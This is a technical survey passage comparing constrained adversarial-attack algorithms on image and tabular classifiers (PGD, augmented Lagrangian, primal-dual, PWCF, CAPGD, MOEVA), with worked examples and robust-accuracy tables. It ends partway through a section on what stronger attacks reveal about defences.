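A successful attack doesn't need a convergence test, because anyone can check that the image meets the constraints and is misclassified. The test matters when an attack fails, but passing it doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, because on a nonconvex loss the KKT conditions can hold at an image that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

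### How PGD and CGD score

| Standard | PGD | CGD |
|---|---|---|
| Objective matches the goal | Depends on the loss | Yes |
| Returned image is feasible | Yes, through clipping | Yes, through clipping the test copy |
| Update accounts for the budget | Yes, for short steps under ℓ∞ | Only after a value crosses its limit |
| Tests for convergence | No | No |

CGD's objective reaches its minimum only on an image that has the target label and lies within the budget. PGD can match this by using the MD loss, since its clip already keeps every candidate within the budget. (Both attacks need rounding to satisfy the 8-bit grid.)

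PGD's update is better justified than its reputation suggests. To first order, its clipped sign step lowers the loss at least as much as any other feasible step that changes each value by no more than α, because it moves each value as far downhill as α and the limits allow.

CGD's penalty has no effect on a value until that value has crossed its limit. The value then settles where the two forces balance, which is where

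slope of the loss = 2(1 − w)s / w,

with s the distance outside the limit. The right-hand side plays the part of a KKT multiplier, so the image x′ satisfies the balance condition while breaking the budget. Clipping puts it back within the budget, but the gradient may be different there.

PGD could test for convergence with little extra computation, since it already computes the gradient and could count the input values that can still move downhill within the constraints. The cycle test of Doldo and colleagues shows only that a run will repeat itself, not that it has converged.

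In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue that the lack of a convergence test makes current evaluations unreliable. They ran Auto-PGD for 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and for 1,000 on 85 images from a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and recorded which iteration gave the best loss. The best iteration varied widely between images and often came after the default limit of 100. The warning is fair but overstates the effect on robust accuracy, because the loss can keep improving long after the network misclassifies the image.

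### Searching for the right weight

The oldest approach puts the constraint into the objective with a fixed weight and then looks for a good weight. As Matyasko and Chau (2021) describe in *PDPGD*, Szegedy and co-authors minimised

size of the perturbation + λ · misclassification loss

for several values of λ, and kept the value that gave the smallest successful perturbation. If λ is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Every value needs a complete optimisation. Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps this structure, with a better loss, a faster optimiser and a binary search.

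An attacker can't choose the weight once and reuse it. Rony and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models. When they ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 with nine weights and up to 1,000 iterations for each, it averaged 7,976 forward passes per image. Allowing ten times as many iterations raised the average to 78,081 but left the median perturbation at 0.40.

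### What one multiplier update does

CGD avoids repeated runs by lowering its weight during a single run, but a squared penalty leaves some overrun at any weight. Multiplier methods remove the overrun in another way. Take a pixel whose loss has a constant slope of 1, and let s be its distance past the upper limit. After dividing by w, CGD's objective for this pixel is

−s + (ρ/2)s², where ρ = 2(1 − w)/w.

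At w = 0.1, ρ is 18, and the pixel settles at s = 1/18 ≈ 0.0556, or 14.2 levels past its limit. An augmented Lagrangian method adds a linear term for the limit:

−s + μs + (ρ/2)s².

It starts with μ = 0, so the pixel again settles 14.2 levels out. The method then updates the multiplier:

new μ = μ + ρs = 0 + 18 × 0.0556 = 1.

The new term cancels the loss's outward push, so the minimum moves to s = 0. The pixel now settles exactly at its limit, with ρ still at 18.

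With the penalty alone, getting the pixel to within 0.1 levels of its limit requires a weight of about 0.0008, which makes ρ about 2,560. Such a large ρ slows the whole search, because plain gradient descent on this objective overshoots and diverges unless its step size is below 2/ρ. A pixel with a slope of 1 that is still inside its limits then moves less than a fifth of a level per iteration, compared with up to 28 levels at ρ = 18. Adam's rescaling only partly eases this. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the general argument that, with multipliers, the violation can shrink quickly without the penalty weight becoming extreme as fast.

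One update is enough here because the loss is linear. If the loss is −s + 2s² instead, the pixel settles 11.6 levels past the limit at first, 2.1 after one update and 0.4 after two. With ρ again fixed at 18, each update removes about four-fifths of the remaining overrun.

A multiplier version of CGD could give each limit its own multiplier. Each of the four toy pixels, with slopes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, would then get a push of the right size. CGD instead has to lower a single weight shared by all four until the steepest pixel returns within its limit. A CIFAR-10 image would require 6,144 multipliers, which would take little memory but would need time to settle, and a run lasts only 100 iterations.

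### An augmented Lagrangian attack

The attack by Rony and colleagues, ALMA, uses a single multiplier for a different constraint. It is a minimum-norm attack, so the distance is the objective and misclassification is the constraint. They express the constraint with a modified DLR loss that is negative only when the image is adversarial. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the constraint value y, which is positive while the attack is failing.
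2. Compute a new multiplier from y, and average it with the old one.
3. Take a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty, and clip the image to the brightness range.
4. Every ten iterations, if the attack has not yet succeeded and y has fallen by less than 5%, multiply ρ by 1.2.

At the end, ALMA returns the smallest successful perturbation it has seen.

For a failing image, the formula for the new multiplier, before averaging, is μ + 2μρy + ρ²y²/2. Both μ and ρ start at 1, so y = 0.5 gives 2.125. With the setting for long runs, the average keeps 90% of the old value, so μ rises only to 1.11. For a successful image with y = −0.5, the formula is μ/(1 − ρy)². From the same starting values, this gives 0.44, and μ falls to 0.94. The weight on misclassification therefore rises while the attack fails and falls once it succeeds, whereas CGD's weight can only fall.

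The textbook augmented Lagrangian method solves each subproblem nearly to convergence before updating the multiplier. Rony and colleagues found this too slow to compete, so their attack, ALMA, updates the multiplier at every iteration. Updating this often made the multiplier spike, so they average it. On one handwritten digit, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also runs for a fixed number of iterations without testing for convergence, so it gives up some of the rigour that motivates augmented Lagrangian methods.

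The table gives median ℓ2 perturbations, averaged geometrically over three models per dataset. The DDN attack projects onto an ℓ2 budget, which it shrinks after a success and enlarges after a failure. All the attacks make about as many backward passes as forward ones.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 median | Forward passes | ImageNet median | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 iterations | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.57 | 7,248 |
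| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Auto-PGD with binary search over ε | 0.38 | 5,345 | 0.34 | 6,096 |
| ALMA, 100 iterations | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 | 100 |
| ALMA, 1,000 iterations | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

ALMA matches Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 and comes within 0.01 of it on ImageNet, with less than a fifth of the computation. It is faster here because Auto-PGD has to start again for each perturbation budget.

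The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are less even. On two of the four models, Auto-PGD and ALMA are within 0.01 of each other. On the other two, both trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, Auto-PGD's medians are 3.36 and 3.57, while ALMA's are 1.55 and 1.26. Projection alone can't explain this gap, because DDN also projects and its medians on the same two models are 1.91 and 0.97, though it failed on 0.7% of the images for the second. How an attack adjusts its budget seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses a multiplier.

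Rony and colleagues did not test ALMA under ℓ∞, so its results say little about the setting in which Lin and colleagues tested CGD.

### A primal-dual attack

Matyasko and Chau did test ℓ∞. Their attack, PDPGD, also searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They describe it as a game between two players. One changes the image to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a smooth misclassification loss. The other adjusts the weights in that sum using only the predicted label, putting more weight on misclassification while the attack is failing and less once it succeeds. Both move at every iteration, so the attack needs no separate runs for different weights.

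An ℓ∞ distance is awkward for gradient methods because its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. PDPGD therefore takes a gradient step on the misclassification loss alone, then applies a proximal operator, which reduces the distance while keeping the result close to the current perturbation. For ℓ∞, the operator lowers the largest changes to a common value, chosen so that the reductions add up to a fixed amount. If three pixels have changed by 8, 5 and 2 levels and the fixed amount is 4, the changes become 4.5, 4.5 and 2.

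This levelling avoids the alternation that Carlini and Wagner saw when they penalised only the largest change. It is the same as clipping every change at 4.5 levels. So under ℓ∞, PDPGD still clips, but it computes the limit as it runs instead of using a preset ε.

Matyasko and Chau compared PDPGD with PGD on three models per dataset at five budgets each. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Both attacks used 100 random restarts on CIFAR-10 and 10 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels changed.

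| Distance | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PDPGD | Restricted ImageNet, PGD | Restricted ImageNet, PDPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 31.65 | 30.83 | 27.39 | 27.54 |
| ℓ2 | 36.90 | 35.89 | 32.70 | 31.21 |
| ℓ1 | 26.46 | 18.36 | 58.89 | 35.21 |
| ℓ0 | 35.23 | 25.00 | 46.56 | 28.75 |

Under ℓ∞, PDPGD beats ordinary PGD with a tuned step size by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but is slightly weaker on Restricted ImageNet. Using Auto-PGD as the baseline might have closed the CIFAR-10 gap. PDPGD's large leads on these two datasets are all under ℓ1 and ℓ0. On MNIST, it also has a large lead under ℓ2 (33.05% against 45.65%) and leads by 1.1 points under ℓ∞.

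PDPGD has the better running times when an evaluator wants results at several budgets. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, covering all five budgets took 12,267 seconds with PGD and 12,060 with PDPGD. With only 10 restarts, PDPGD took 1,358 seconds and still reached 31.24%. For a single budget, an evaluator could skip most of PGD's running time but not PDPGD's.

### Why ℓ1 projection is easy to get wrong

PDPGD's lead under ℓ1 may partly reflect a weakness in how attacks at the time projected. Early attacks projected onto the distance limit and then clipped to the brightness range. Liang and colleagues prove that this gives the nearest feasible point under ℓ∞, whichever step comes first, but it doesn't under ℓ1.

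Projecting a step onto an ℓ1 budget and then clipping it to the brightness range may not give the nearest feasible point. Suppose the budget allows a total change of 8 levels, a step proposes +7 for each of two pixels, and the first pixel is one level below white. Projection gives (4, 4), and clipping then gives (1, 4), which uses only 5 of the 8 levels. The nearest feasible point is (1, 7). Croce and Hein identified this problem in *Mind the Box* and derived an exact projection onto both constraints together.

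With a good projection, the ℓ1 gap can disappear. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, Liang and colleagues found that Auto-PGD reduced accuracy from 73.29% to zero, while their own solver reduced it to 0.01%.

For ℓ2, projecting in two stages always gives a feasible image, but not necessarily the nearest one. Auto-PGD clips to the brightness range first, and Liang and colleagues find that this order comes much closer to the true projection than the reverse.

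### A general solver with a convergence test

PWCF, the solver from Liang and colleagues, is the only one here that tests for convergence. It adapts PyGRANSO, a general-purpose program for constrained problems whose functions may have kinks, as neural networks often do.

Thousands of separate pixel limits would make PyGRANSO very slow, so PWCF first combines them into one constraint. It computes how far each value lies outside its limits, squares these overruns, adds them up, takes the square root and requires the result to be zero. Under ℓ∞, this result is the square root of CGD's boundary penalty if both cover the same limits. Unlike the squared penalty, the combined constraint has a definite slope as soon as any value crosses its limit, so a finite weight can hold the image at the limit. The drawback is a kink at the limit, which PyGRANSO can handle.

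Each iteration then has four parts:

1. Approximate the loss and the constraints near the current image, and solve this simpler problem for a direction.
2. If the direction would not reduce the violation enough, lower the weight on the loss and solve again.
3. Search along the direction for a suitable step length.
4. Stop if the violation is below a tolerance and some combination of recent gradients nearly cancels out.

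The cancellation test approximates the KKT balance. It uses several recent gradients because a single gradient near a kink can stay large even at the minimum.

Like CGD, PWCF only ever lowers its weight on the loss. It does so when the predicted progress towards feasibility is too small, whereas CGD does so when the largest overrun exceeds a threshold. Liang and colleagues also had to cap the loss shortly after the point of misclassification, because otherwise the solver kept raising the loss and made slow progress towards feasibility. Lin and colleagues' MD loss stops at zero for much the same reason.

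PWCF enforces feasibility less strictly than PGD. Its usual tolerance of 0.01 would allow one pixel to exceed its limit by 2.55 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to exceed theirs by about 0.05 levels each. Clipping the final image would fix this, but it could also undo an attack that only narrowly succeeded.

For fixed budgets, Liang and colleagues ran Auto-PGD and PWCF with each of two losses, cross-entropy and a margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one). The table gives robust accuracy in per cent after combining the results from the two losses.

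| Dataset and budget | Auto-PGD | PWCF | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.33 | 68.17 | 67.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 80.92 | 80.87 | 80.77 |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 45.20 | 47.72 | 45.12 |
| ImageNet subset, ℓ2, 4.7 | 40.86 | 40.60 | 40.46 |

PWCF is weaker under ℓ∞ and very slightly stronger under ℓ2, and takes about ten times as long. Adding it to Auto-PGD lowers robust accuracy by 0.07 to 0.40 points. Liang and colleagues present PWCF as a reliable supplement to existing attacks on these distances and don't claim that it beats them.

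Scaling seems to matter more than the solver's rigour. With cross-entropy under ℓ∞, PWCF left the CIFAR-10 model with 88.71% accuracy, barely below its ordinary 90.81%, probably because the gradient of that loss grew too large relative to the constraint. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓ_p Metrics* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that lowered accuracy to 73.6% with cross-entropy and 72.8% with the margin loss, on what appears to be the same model. The later version did better with the margin loss, lowering accuracy to 68.20%, but much worse with cross-entropy. Several details changed between the versions, including the cap on cross-entropy, and the results changed by far more than the gap between PWCF and Auto-PGD.

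PWCF does better as a minimum-norm attack. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, its average ℓ1 perturbation was 12.02, against 13.92 for FAB, which treats the border between classes as flat and projects onto it. Under ℓ∞, both averaged 0.0298. PWCF was also faster than FAB on average, except under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

### Distances without a simple projection

General solvers have a clearer advantage when no formula gives the nearest feasible image, as with the perceptual distance LPIPS. LPIPS passes the original and perturbed images through a separate network and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. This matches human judgements of similarity better than many simpler measures do. However, the images within a given LPIPS distance of the original form an irregular region, and projecting onto it is itself a hard optimisation problem.

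Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with three earlier attacks on the 5,000 validation images of the ImageNet subset, at an LPIPS budget of 0.5. With the margin loss, the success rates were:

| Attack | How it handles the budget | Feasible successes | Infeasible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | Approximate projection | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | Penalty, quicker version | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | Penalty | 97.0% | 0% |
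| PWCF | General solver | 100% | 0% |

The budget of 0.5 is generous enough that a good attack should succeed nearly every time, since PWCF found a perturbation well below 0.5 on all 85 images for which Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest one. Approximate projection falls short of that standard, while an ordinary penalty almost meets it. Most of the gain therefore comes from abandoning projection, and the more rigorous solver adds only the last three percentage points. The loss also matters, since with cross-entropy PWCF's success rate falls to 93.6% and LPA's to 80.5%.

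Rony and colleagues tested attacks that look for the smallest adversarial perturbation as measured by LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, ALMA reached a median distance of 0.0060 with 1,000 forward passes, while a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to LPIPS reached 0.0047 with 6,658. ALMA did better on the undefended model, with a median of 0.0012 against 0.0032 for Carlini-Wagner. But on the two adversarially trained models, Carlini-Wagner's slower search over penalty weights found perturbations two to three times smaller, with medians of 0.0050 and 0.0064 against ALMA's 0.0101 and 0.0182. On ImageNet, ALMA did better on average, at 0.0113 against 0.0207.

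ALMA did better under CIEDE2000, a measure of how different two colours look to people. Its average distance was lower on both datasets (0.78 against 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 against 1.39 on ImageNet), and it used about a sixth of the forward passes. It also beat PerC-AL, an attack designed for this distance, by a wide margin, but Rony and colleagues found that PerC-AL's code computed the distance and its gradient incorrectly.

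Liang and colleagues also tried PWCF on ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, for which they had no other attack to compare it with. They first searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 60 images, then ran fixed-budget attacks at 0.8 and 1.2 times that size. The first search had already found an adversarial example within the larger budget for every image, yet robust accuracy at that budget was still 13% for ℓ1.5 and 1% for ℓ8. A solver with a convergence test can therefore fail to find an adversarial example even when one is known to exist.

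### When a constrained solver earns its cost

Under ℓ∞ at a single budget, projection is exact, takes almost no computation and performs about as well as every more elaborate method here. PDPGD's largest average advantage over PGD is 1.1 points, on MNIST, and PWCF does worse than Auto-PGD. CGD's targeted gain over Auto-PGD with the same loss is no more than about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. The tests use different models and goals, so their results can't rank the three methods, but none suggests that projection weakens ℓ∞ attacks much.

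ALMA is more useful when the evaluator wants the smallest perturbation for each image. Running Auto-PGD against nine target classes, at 100 iterations each, takes up to 1,800 queries for one perturbation budget. ALMA takes 2,000 and returns a distance for each image, which gives accuracy at every budget. Repeating Auto-PGD in a binary search to find these distances took an average of 10,666 queries on CIFAR-10. ALMA therefore saves about 80% of the queries if the evaluator needs accuracy at every budget, but none if one budget is enough.

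A penalty or multiplier is almost necessary for perceptual distances and other constraints that lack an easy projection. Recent work still uses both. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian to find one perturbation that works on many inputs while each altered input satisfies a set of constraints. It keeps the squared penalty alongside the multipliers because the penalty steers the search towards feasible inputs even when the early multipliers are poor.

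*Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) instead resorts to a squared penalty. It uses attacks for the unusual purpose of finding directions that improve a design when a neural network forms part of the objective. The paper reports that no available attack solver supported constraints on the input. PyGRANSO can handle such constraints in principle, so the obstacle may lie more in the standard attack packages than in the mathematics.

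## What happens when inputs must also obey validity rules?

Small changes to an image's pixels still leave a valid image, but a small change to a loan application can produce a record that couldn't exist. The lender sets some fields, others must be whole numbers, and some are calculated from other fields. Validity rules like these shrink the feasible set, so they can't help an ideal attacker. They also make the search harder, because a step along the gradient usually violates them.

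### An impossible loan

Take a rejected application for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, attack models that score loans from the company Lending Club. In their data, the instalment I depends on the loan L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

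The instalment for this application is $332.14 a month. Suppose the attack rescales each field to run from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means a loan of $40,000, a rate of 3%, 40 open accounts or an instalment of $1,600, depending on the field. The term runs from 36 months at 0 to 60 months at 1. The table shows one PGD step of 0.01 in the direction that favours approval.

| Field | Rule | Original | After the step | After repair |
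|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Any amount | $10,000 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Monthly rate | Lender sets it | 1% | 0.97% | 1% |
| Term | 36 or 60 months | 36 | 36.24 | 36 |
| Open accounts | Whole number | 8 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Instalment | Follows from the formula | $332.14 | $316.14 | $318.86 |

Only the new loan amount is valid. The attack can leave the rate unchanged by setting its gradient to zero, and it can round the term and the number of accounts. However, rounding cancels both changes here, and an attack that rounded after every step of this size would never change those fields. The instalment is harder to correct because its valid value depends on the other fields.

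Real attacks produce similarly invalid inputs. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a classifier that detects malicious web domains. One resulting record had a single IP address making 233.56 connections to a domain, but an average of 59.94 connections per address.

Repairing records after the attack has finished largely failed in two studies. When Chernikova and Oprea tried it, only 2 of 412 repaired records still fooled the classifier (about 0.5%, although they report 0.005%). In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record nearby. On CTU-13, a dataset of botnet and other network traffic, every record became valid but none fooled the model. On the loan data, only 2.43% became valid, and again none fooled the model.

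An attack can sometimes succeed even if it enforces the validity rules only after perturbing a record. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, CaFA, which projects the perturbed record onto rules mined from the data. According to the paper's summary, CaFA produces more records that both fool the model and satisfy the rules than earlier methods do.

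### Updating dependent fields together

FENCE, the attack by Chernikova and Oprea, keeps the record valid throughout the search. A person first sorts the dependent fields into families, chooses a representative field for each family and writes rules for updating the others. Each iteration then works as follows:

1. Find the changeable field with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to a family, move the representative along its own gradient and recompute the rest of the family.
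3. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the move and try again.
4. If the field has no family, move it alone and project the record back to the distance limit.

In the loan example, the amount could be the representative. Lowering it to $9,600 would automatically set the instalment to $318.86. FENCE supports rules for ranges, ratios, sums and averages, but not for whole numbers in general, so the corrected version of the impossible domain record still has 233.56 connections.

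On CTU-13, where the attacker could only add traffic, FENCE succeeded on 99% of botnet records at an ℓ2 distance of 16. One successful attack added 12 connections, each sending 87 packets of 1,292 bytes. On the domain classifier, FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of records at a distance of 20. Choosing fields at random succeeded on 91.7%, so picking the field with the largest gradient helped little at that distance.

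Chernikova and Oprea also tried replacing the distance limit with a penalty on distance, and the success rate on the domain classifier fell to 79%. This is only weak evidence against CGD's approach, because their penalty pulls the record towards the original even when it is well within the limit, whereas CGD's penalty is zero there.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

C-PGD (constrained projected gradient descent), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a name much like CGD's, but it projects onto the budget, as PGD does, and penalises broken validity rules instead. It converts each rule into a number that is zero when the record obeys the rule:

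| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A ≤ B | max(0, A − B) |
| A = B | \|A − B\| |
| Both of two rules | Sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | Smaller of their penalties |

With the rate and term restored, the instalment after the PGD step is $316.14 but should be $318.86. The penalty is the difference, $2.72, or 0.0017 on the rescaled field. Its gradient pushes the attack towards a higher instalment or a smaller loan. C-PGD tries to maximise the classification loss minus the sum of all the penalties.

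It is hard to satisfy an equation exactly with steps of a fixed size. If the attack raises the instalment by another $16, it overshoots, and the error grows from $2.72 to $13.28. Smaller steps reduce the error but rarely remove it. C-PGD supplements its penalties with a repair function for rules whose penalties are not convex.

The 2021 results were poor. On a neural network trained on the loan data, plain PGD fooled the model on 22.20% of records, but none of the altered records were valid. C-PGD fooled it on 22.03%, but more than half of those altered records were still invalid, which left a valid success rate of 9.85% of all records. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 raised that rate only to 10.75%.

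On CTU-13, C-PGD fooled the model on 17.57% of records, but none of the altered records it produced were valid. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this failure to the dataset's 360 rules, whose penalties can have conflicting gradients.

### Repairing after every step

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD's weakness was its search method. Their attack, CAPGD, keeps the penalties and adds Auto-PGD's momentum and rule for shortening steps. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point. After every iteration, it repairs the record by recomputing any field that a rule sets equal to a formula, such as the instalment in the loan table.

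Unlike clipping under ℓ∞, such a repair can make even a short sign step raise the loss. On the rescaled fields, the instalment has to change by 0.83 times as much as the loan. Suppose the attack minimises a loss with a slope of +1 for the loan and −2 for the instalment. A sign step lowers the loan by 0.01 and raises the instalment by 0.01, so the loss falls by 0.03. The repair then replaces the instalment's rise with a fall of 0.0083, which leaves the loss about 0.007 higher than before the step.

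The attacker should have asked for a larger loan. The same mistake can occur in FENCE, because it moves the representative field along that field's own gradient. An attack could avoid this by substituting the formula into the model before computing the gradient. The loan's slope would then be 1 − 2 × 0.83 = −0.66, which has the correct sign.

The repair can also take a record outside the budget, because CAPGD repairs the record after projecting it. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the projection would allow the loan alone to rise by 0.5, or $20,000. The repair would then raise the instalment by 0.415, bringing the total distance to 0.65, and the final check would reject the record.

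### The 2024 comparison

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues compared C-PGD and CAPGD on five neural networks for tabular data, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only correctly classified records from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. Attacks that produced invalid records counted as failures.

The table shows percentage accuracy with no attack, under C-PGD, and under CAPGD. URL is a dataset of web addresses for detecting phishing, LCLD is the loan data, and WiDS records whether intensive-care patients survived.

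| Model | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 / 91.9 / 10.9 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 27.1 | 75.5 / 75.2 / 48.0 |
| RLN | 94.4 / 92.8 / 12.6 | 68.3 / 68.3 / 0.2 | 77.5 / 77.3 / 61.8 |
| VIME | 92.5 / 90.7 / 56.3 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 2.6 | 72.3 / 71.5 / 51.4 |
| STG | 93.3 / 93.3 / 72.6 | 66.4 / 66.4 / 55.5 | 77.6 / 77.5 / 65.1 |
| TabNet | 93.4 / 88.5 / 19.3 | 67.4 / 67.4 / 6.3 | 79.7 / 76.0 / 10.2 |

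C-PGD barely affected any of these models, while CAPGD lowered TabTransformer's accuracy on URL by 82.7 points. On the fourth dataset, CTU-13, neither attack lowered the accuracy of any of the five models, which stayed at 95.1% to 97.8%.

CAPGD also uses penalties, so we can't conclude that penalties don't work and repairs do. Simonetto and colleagues removed CAPGD's other parts one at a time and tested each version. The next table averages their results over the five models.

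| Attack | URL | LCLD | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 67.7 | 76.5 |
| C-PGD | 91.4 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| CAPGD without adaptive steps | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |
| CAPGD without the start at the original record | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |
| CAPGD without the random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| CAPGD without repair at each iteration | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| Full CAPGD | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |

The repair made no difference on URL and WiDS. TabTransformer's accuracy on URL was 10.9% with or without it, so the repair can't have caused the drop from 91.9%. Adaptive steps mattered most on those two datasets.

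On the loan data, the repair was the most valuable of the four parts, lowering average accuracy by 12 points. The type of rule may explain the difference. The loan rules include equations, such as the instalment formula, which a penalty rarely satisfies exactly. The URL rules that Simonetto and colleagues describe are if-then rules and inequalities, such as a hostname being no longer than the full address. The repair only recomputes fields fixed by an equation, so it may have had nothing to change in the URL data.

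C-PGD's step schedule also severely limited it. The attack took only ten steps, with a step size that started at a tenth of the budget and shrank tenfold each time. If the attack scales each step to that size, as ℓ2 attacks usually do, the ten steps together cover at most 11% of the budget. CAPGD's first step is 20 times as long as C-PGD's. With the 1,000 iterations used in the 2021 tests, the same schedule would have allowed about 140 steps at each of the larger step sizes.

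With well-chosen steps, penalties seem to be enough for the rules in URL and WiDS, so the comparison doesn't show that they are too weak in general. When a rule is an equation, an attack does better if it also restores the exact value as it runs. CGD's clipped test copy serves a similar purpose.

### What a search without gradients adds

CTU-13 calls for a different approach. MOEVA, which Simonetto and colleagues also introduced in 2021, is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's predicted probabilities. It starts with copies of the original record, which is valid, then mixes and randomly alters them over many generations. It scores each candidate on three separate quantities:

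- the probability of the class the attacker wants to escape
- the distance from the original record
- the total penalty for broken rules

MOEVA keeps the scores separate, so it doesn't need weights to balance them. It can keep one candidate that nearly fools the model and another that obeys every rule, then combine fields from both. C-PGD follows a single record and adds all the gradients together. In the 2021 tests, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of loan records and 100% of CTU-13 records.

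MOEVA is slow, so the combined attack CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. For TabTransformer on URL, CAPGD reduced accuracy to 10.9% in one second, while MOEVA alone reduced it to 18.2% in 75 seconds. CAA reduced it to 8.9% in 17 seconds. The two attacks complement each other. In a comparison that also included another search attack, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MOEVA succeeded on another 953.

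On CTU-13, all of CAA's successes came from MOEVA. Accuracy fell to zero for TabNet and to 40.8% for VIME, but only to 94.0% for RLN, while TabTransformer and STG stayed at 95.3%. Simonetto and colleagues report that RLN's accuracy fell below 40% when they doubled the search from 100 to 200 generations, and to zero at 1,000. TabTransformer and STG remained robust in the longer searches.

FENCE follows gradients and succeeded on traffic from the same source as the CTU-13 results, so those results don't prove that gradients are useless under complicated rules. FENCE attacked a different network, and its distance limit of 16 may not be on the same scale as the 0.5 used in 2024. But a larger distance limit alone is unlikely to explain its success, because C-PGD failed in 2021 at every limit from 0.5 to 8. FENCE's rules for updating whole families of features probably helped.

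### Extra rules as a defence

A defender might add validity rules to obstruct attacks. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues created new yes-or-no fields, each recording whether exactly one of two existing fields was at or above its average. They retrained the models with these fields and required every altered record to keep them consistent with the existing ones. MOEVA's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to zero on the CTU-13 network.

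These figures may overstate the protection. An attack that recomputed each new field from the two existing ones, much as FENCE updates a family, would always satisfy the added rules. A deployed system would presumably compute the fields itself, so they would be correct whatever the attacker did. The new fields could still make attacks harder by changing the model's prediction, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the difficulty of obeying the rules.

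### Tabular foundation models

More recent models, called tabular foundation models, learn from large collections of synthetic tables and can classify new kinds of record without retraining. The user supplies labelled examples, called the context, along with the record to classify. In 2025, Djilani and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, at the same budget of 0.5. The table shows percentage accuracy on the class the attacker wants to escape.

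| Model and dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, URL | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2, WiDS | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL, URL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL, LCLD | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL, WiDS | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

Both models were less robust than STG under CAA. STG kept between 52.6% and 63.6% accuracy on the three datasets. Djilani and colleagues left out CTU-13, the dataset on which CAPGD failed in 2024, because it has 756 fields and the models accept at most 500.

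The search matters more for these models than for most of the earlier ones. On URL, CAPGD alone overstates TabICL's robustness, since accuracy is 82.9% under CAPGD but falls to 20.2% when MOEVA is added. A longer search could lower it further, as accuracy on URL more than halved for both models when the search grew from 50 to 200 generations.

Djilani and colleagues also tried a defence that places adversarial records with correct labels in the model's context and leaves its weights unchanged. When they generated those records with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's accuracy on URL rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. Generating the records with CAA instead raised accuracy under CAA to 69.4%.

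## What does a stronger attack show about a defence?

When its context contained adversarial examples generated by CAPGD, TabPFNv2 looked robust under CAPGD but not under CAA. High robust accuracy can therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack.

### Why the measured figure can only fall

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because it counts an image as robust whenever the attacks fail, even if they missed an adversarial example. A later attack's failure doesn't undo an earlier success, so further attacks can lower the figure but never raise it, as long as the evaluator keeps every success.

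Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and an evaluator runs two untargeted attacks:

| Images | Attack A | Attack B | Does an adversarial example exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| 3, 4 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes |
| 5 | Fails | Succeeds | Yes |
| 6 | Fails | Fails | Yes |
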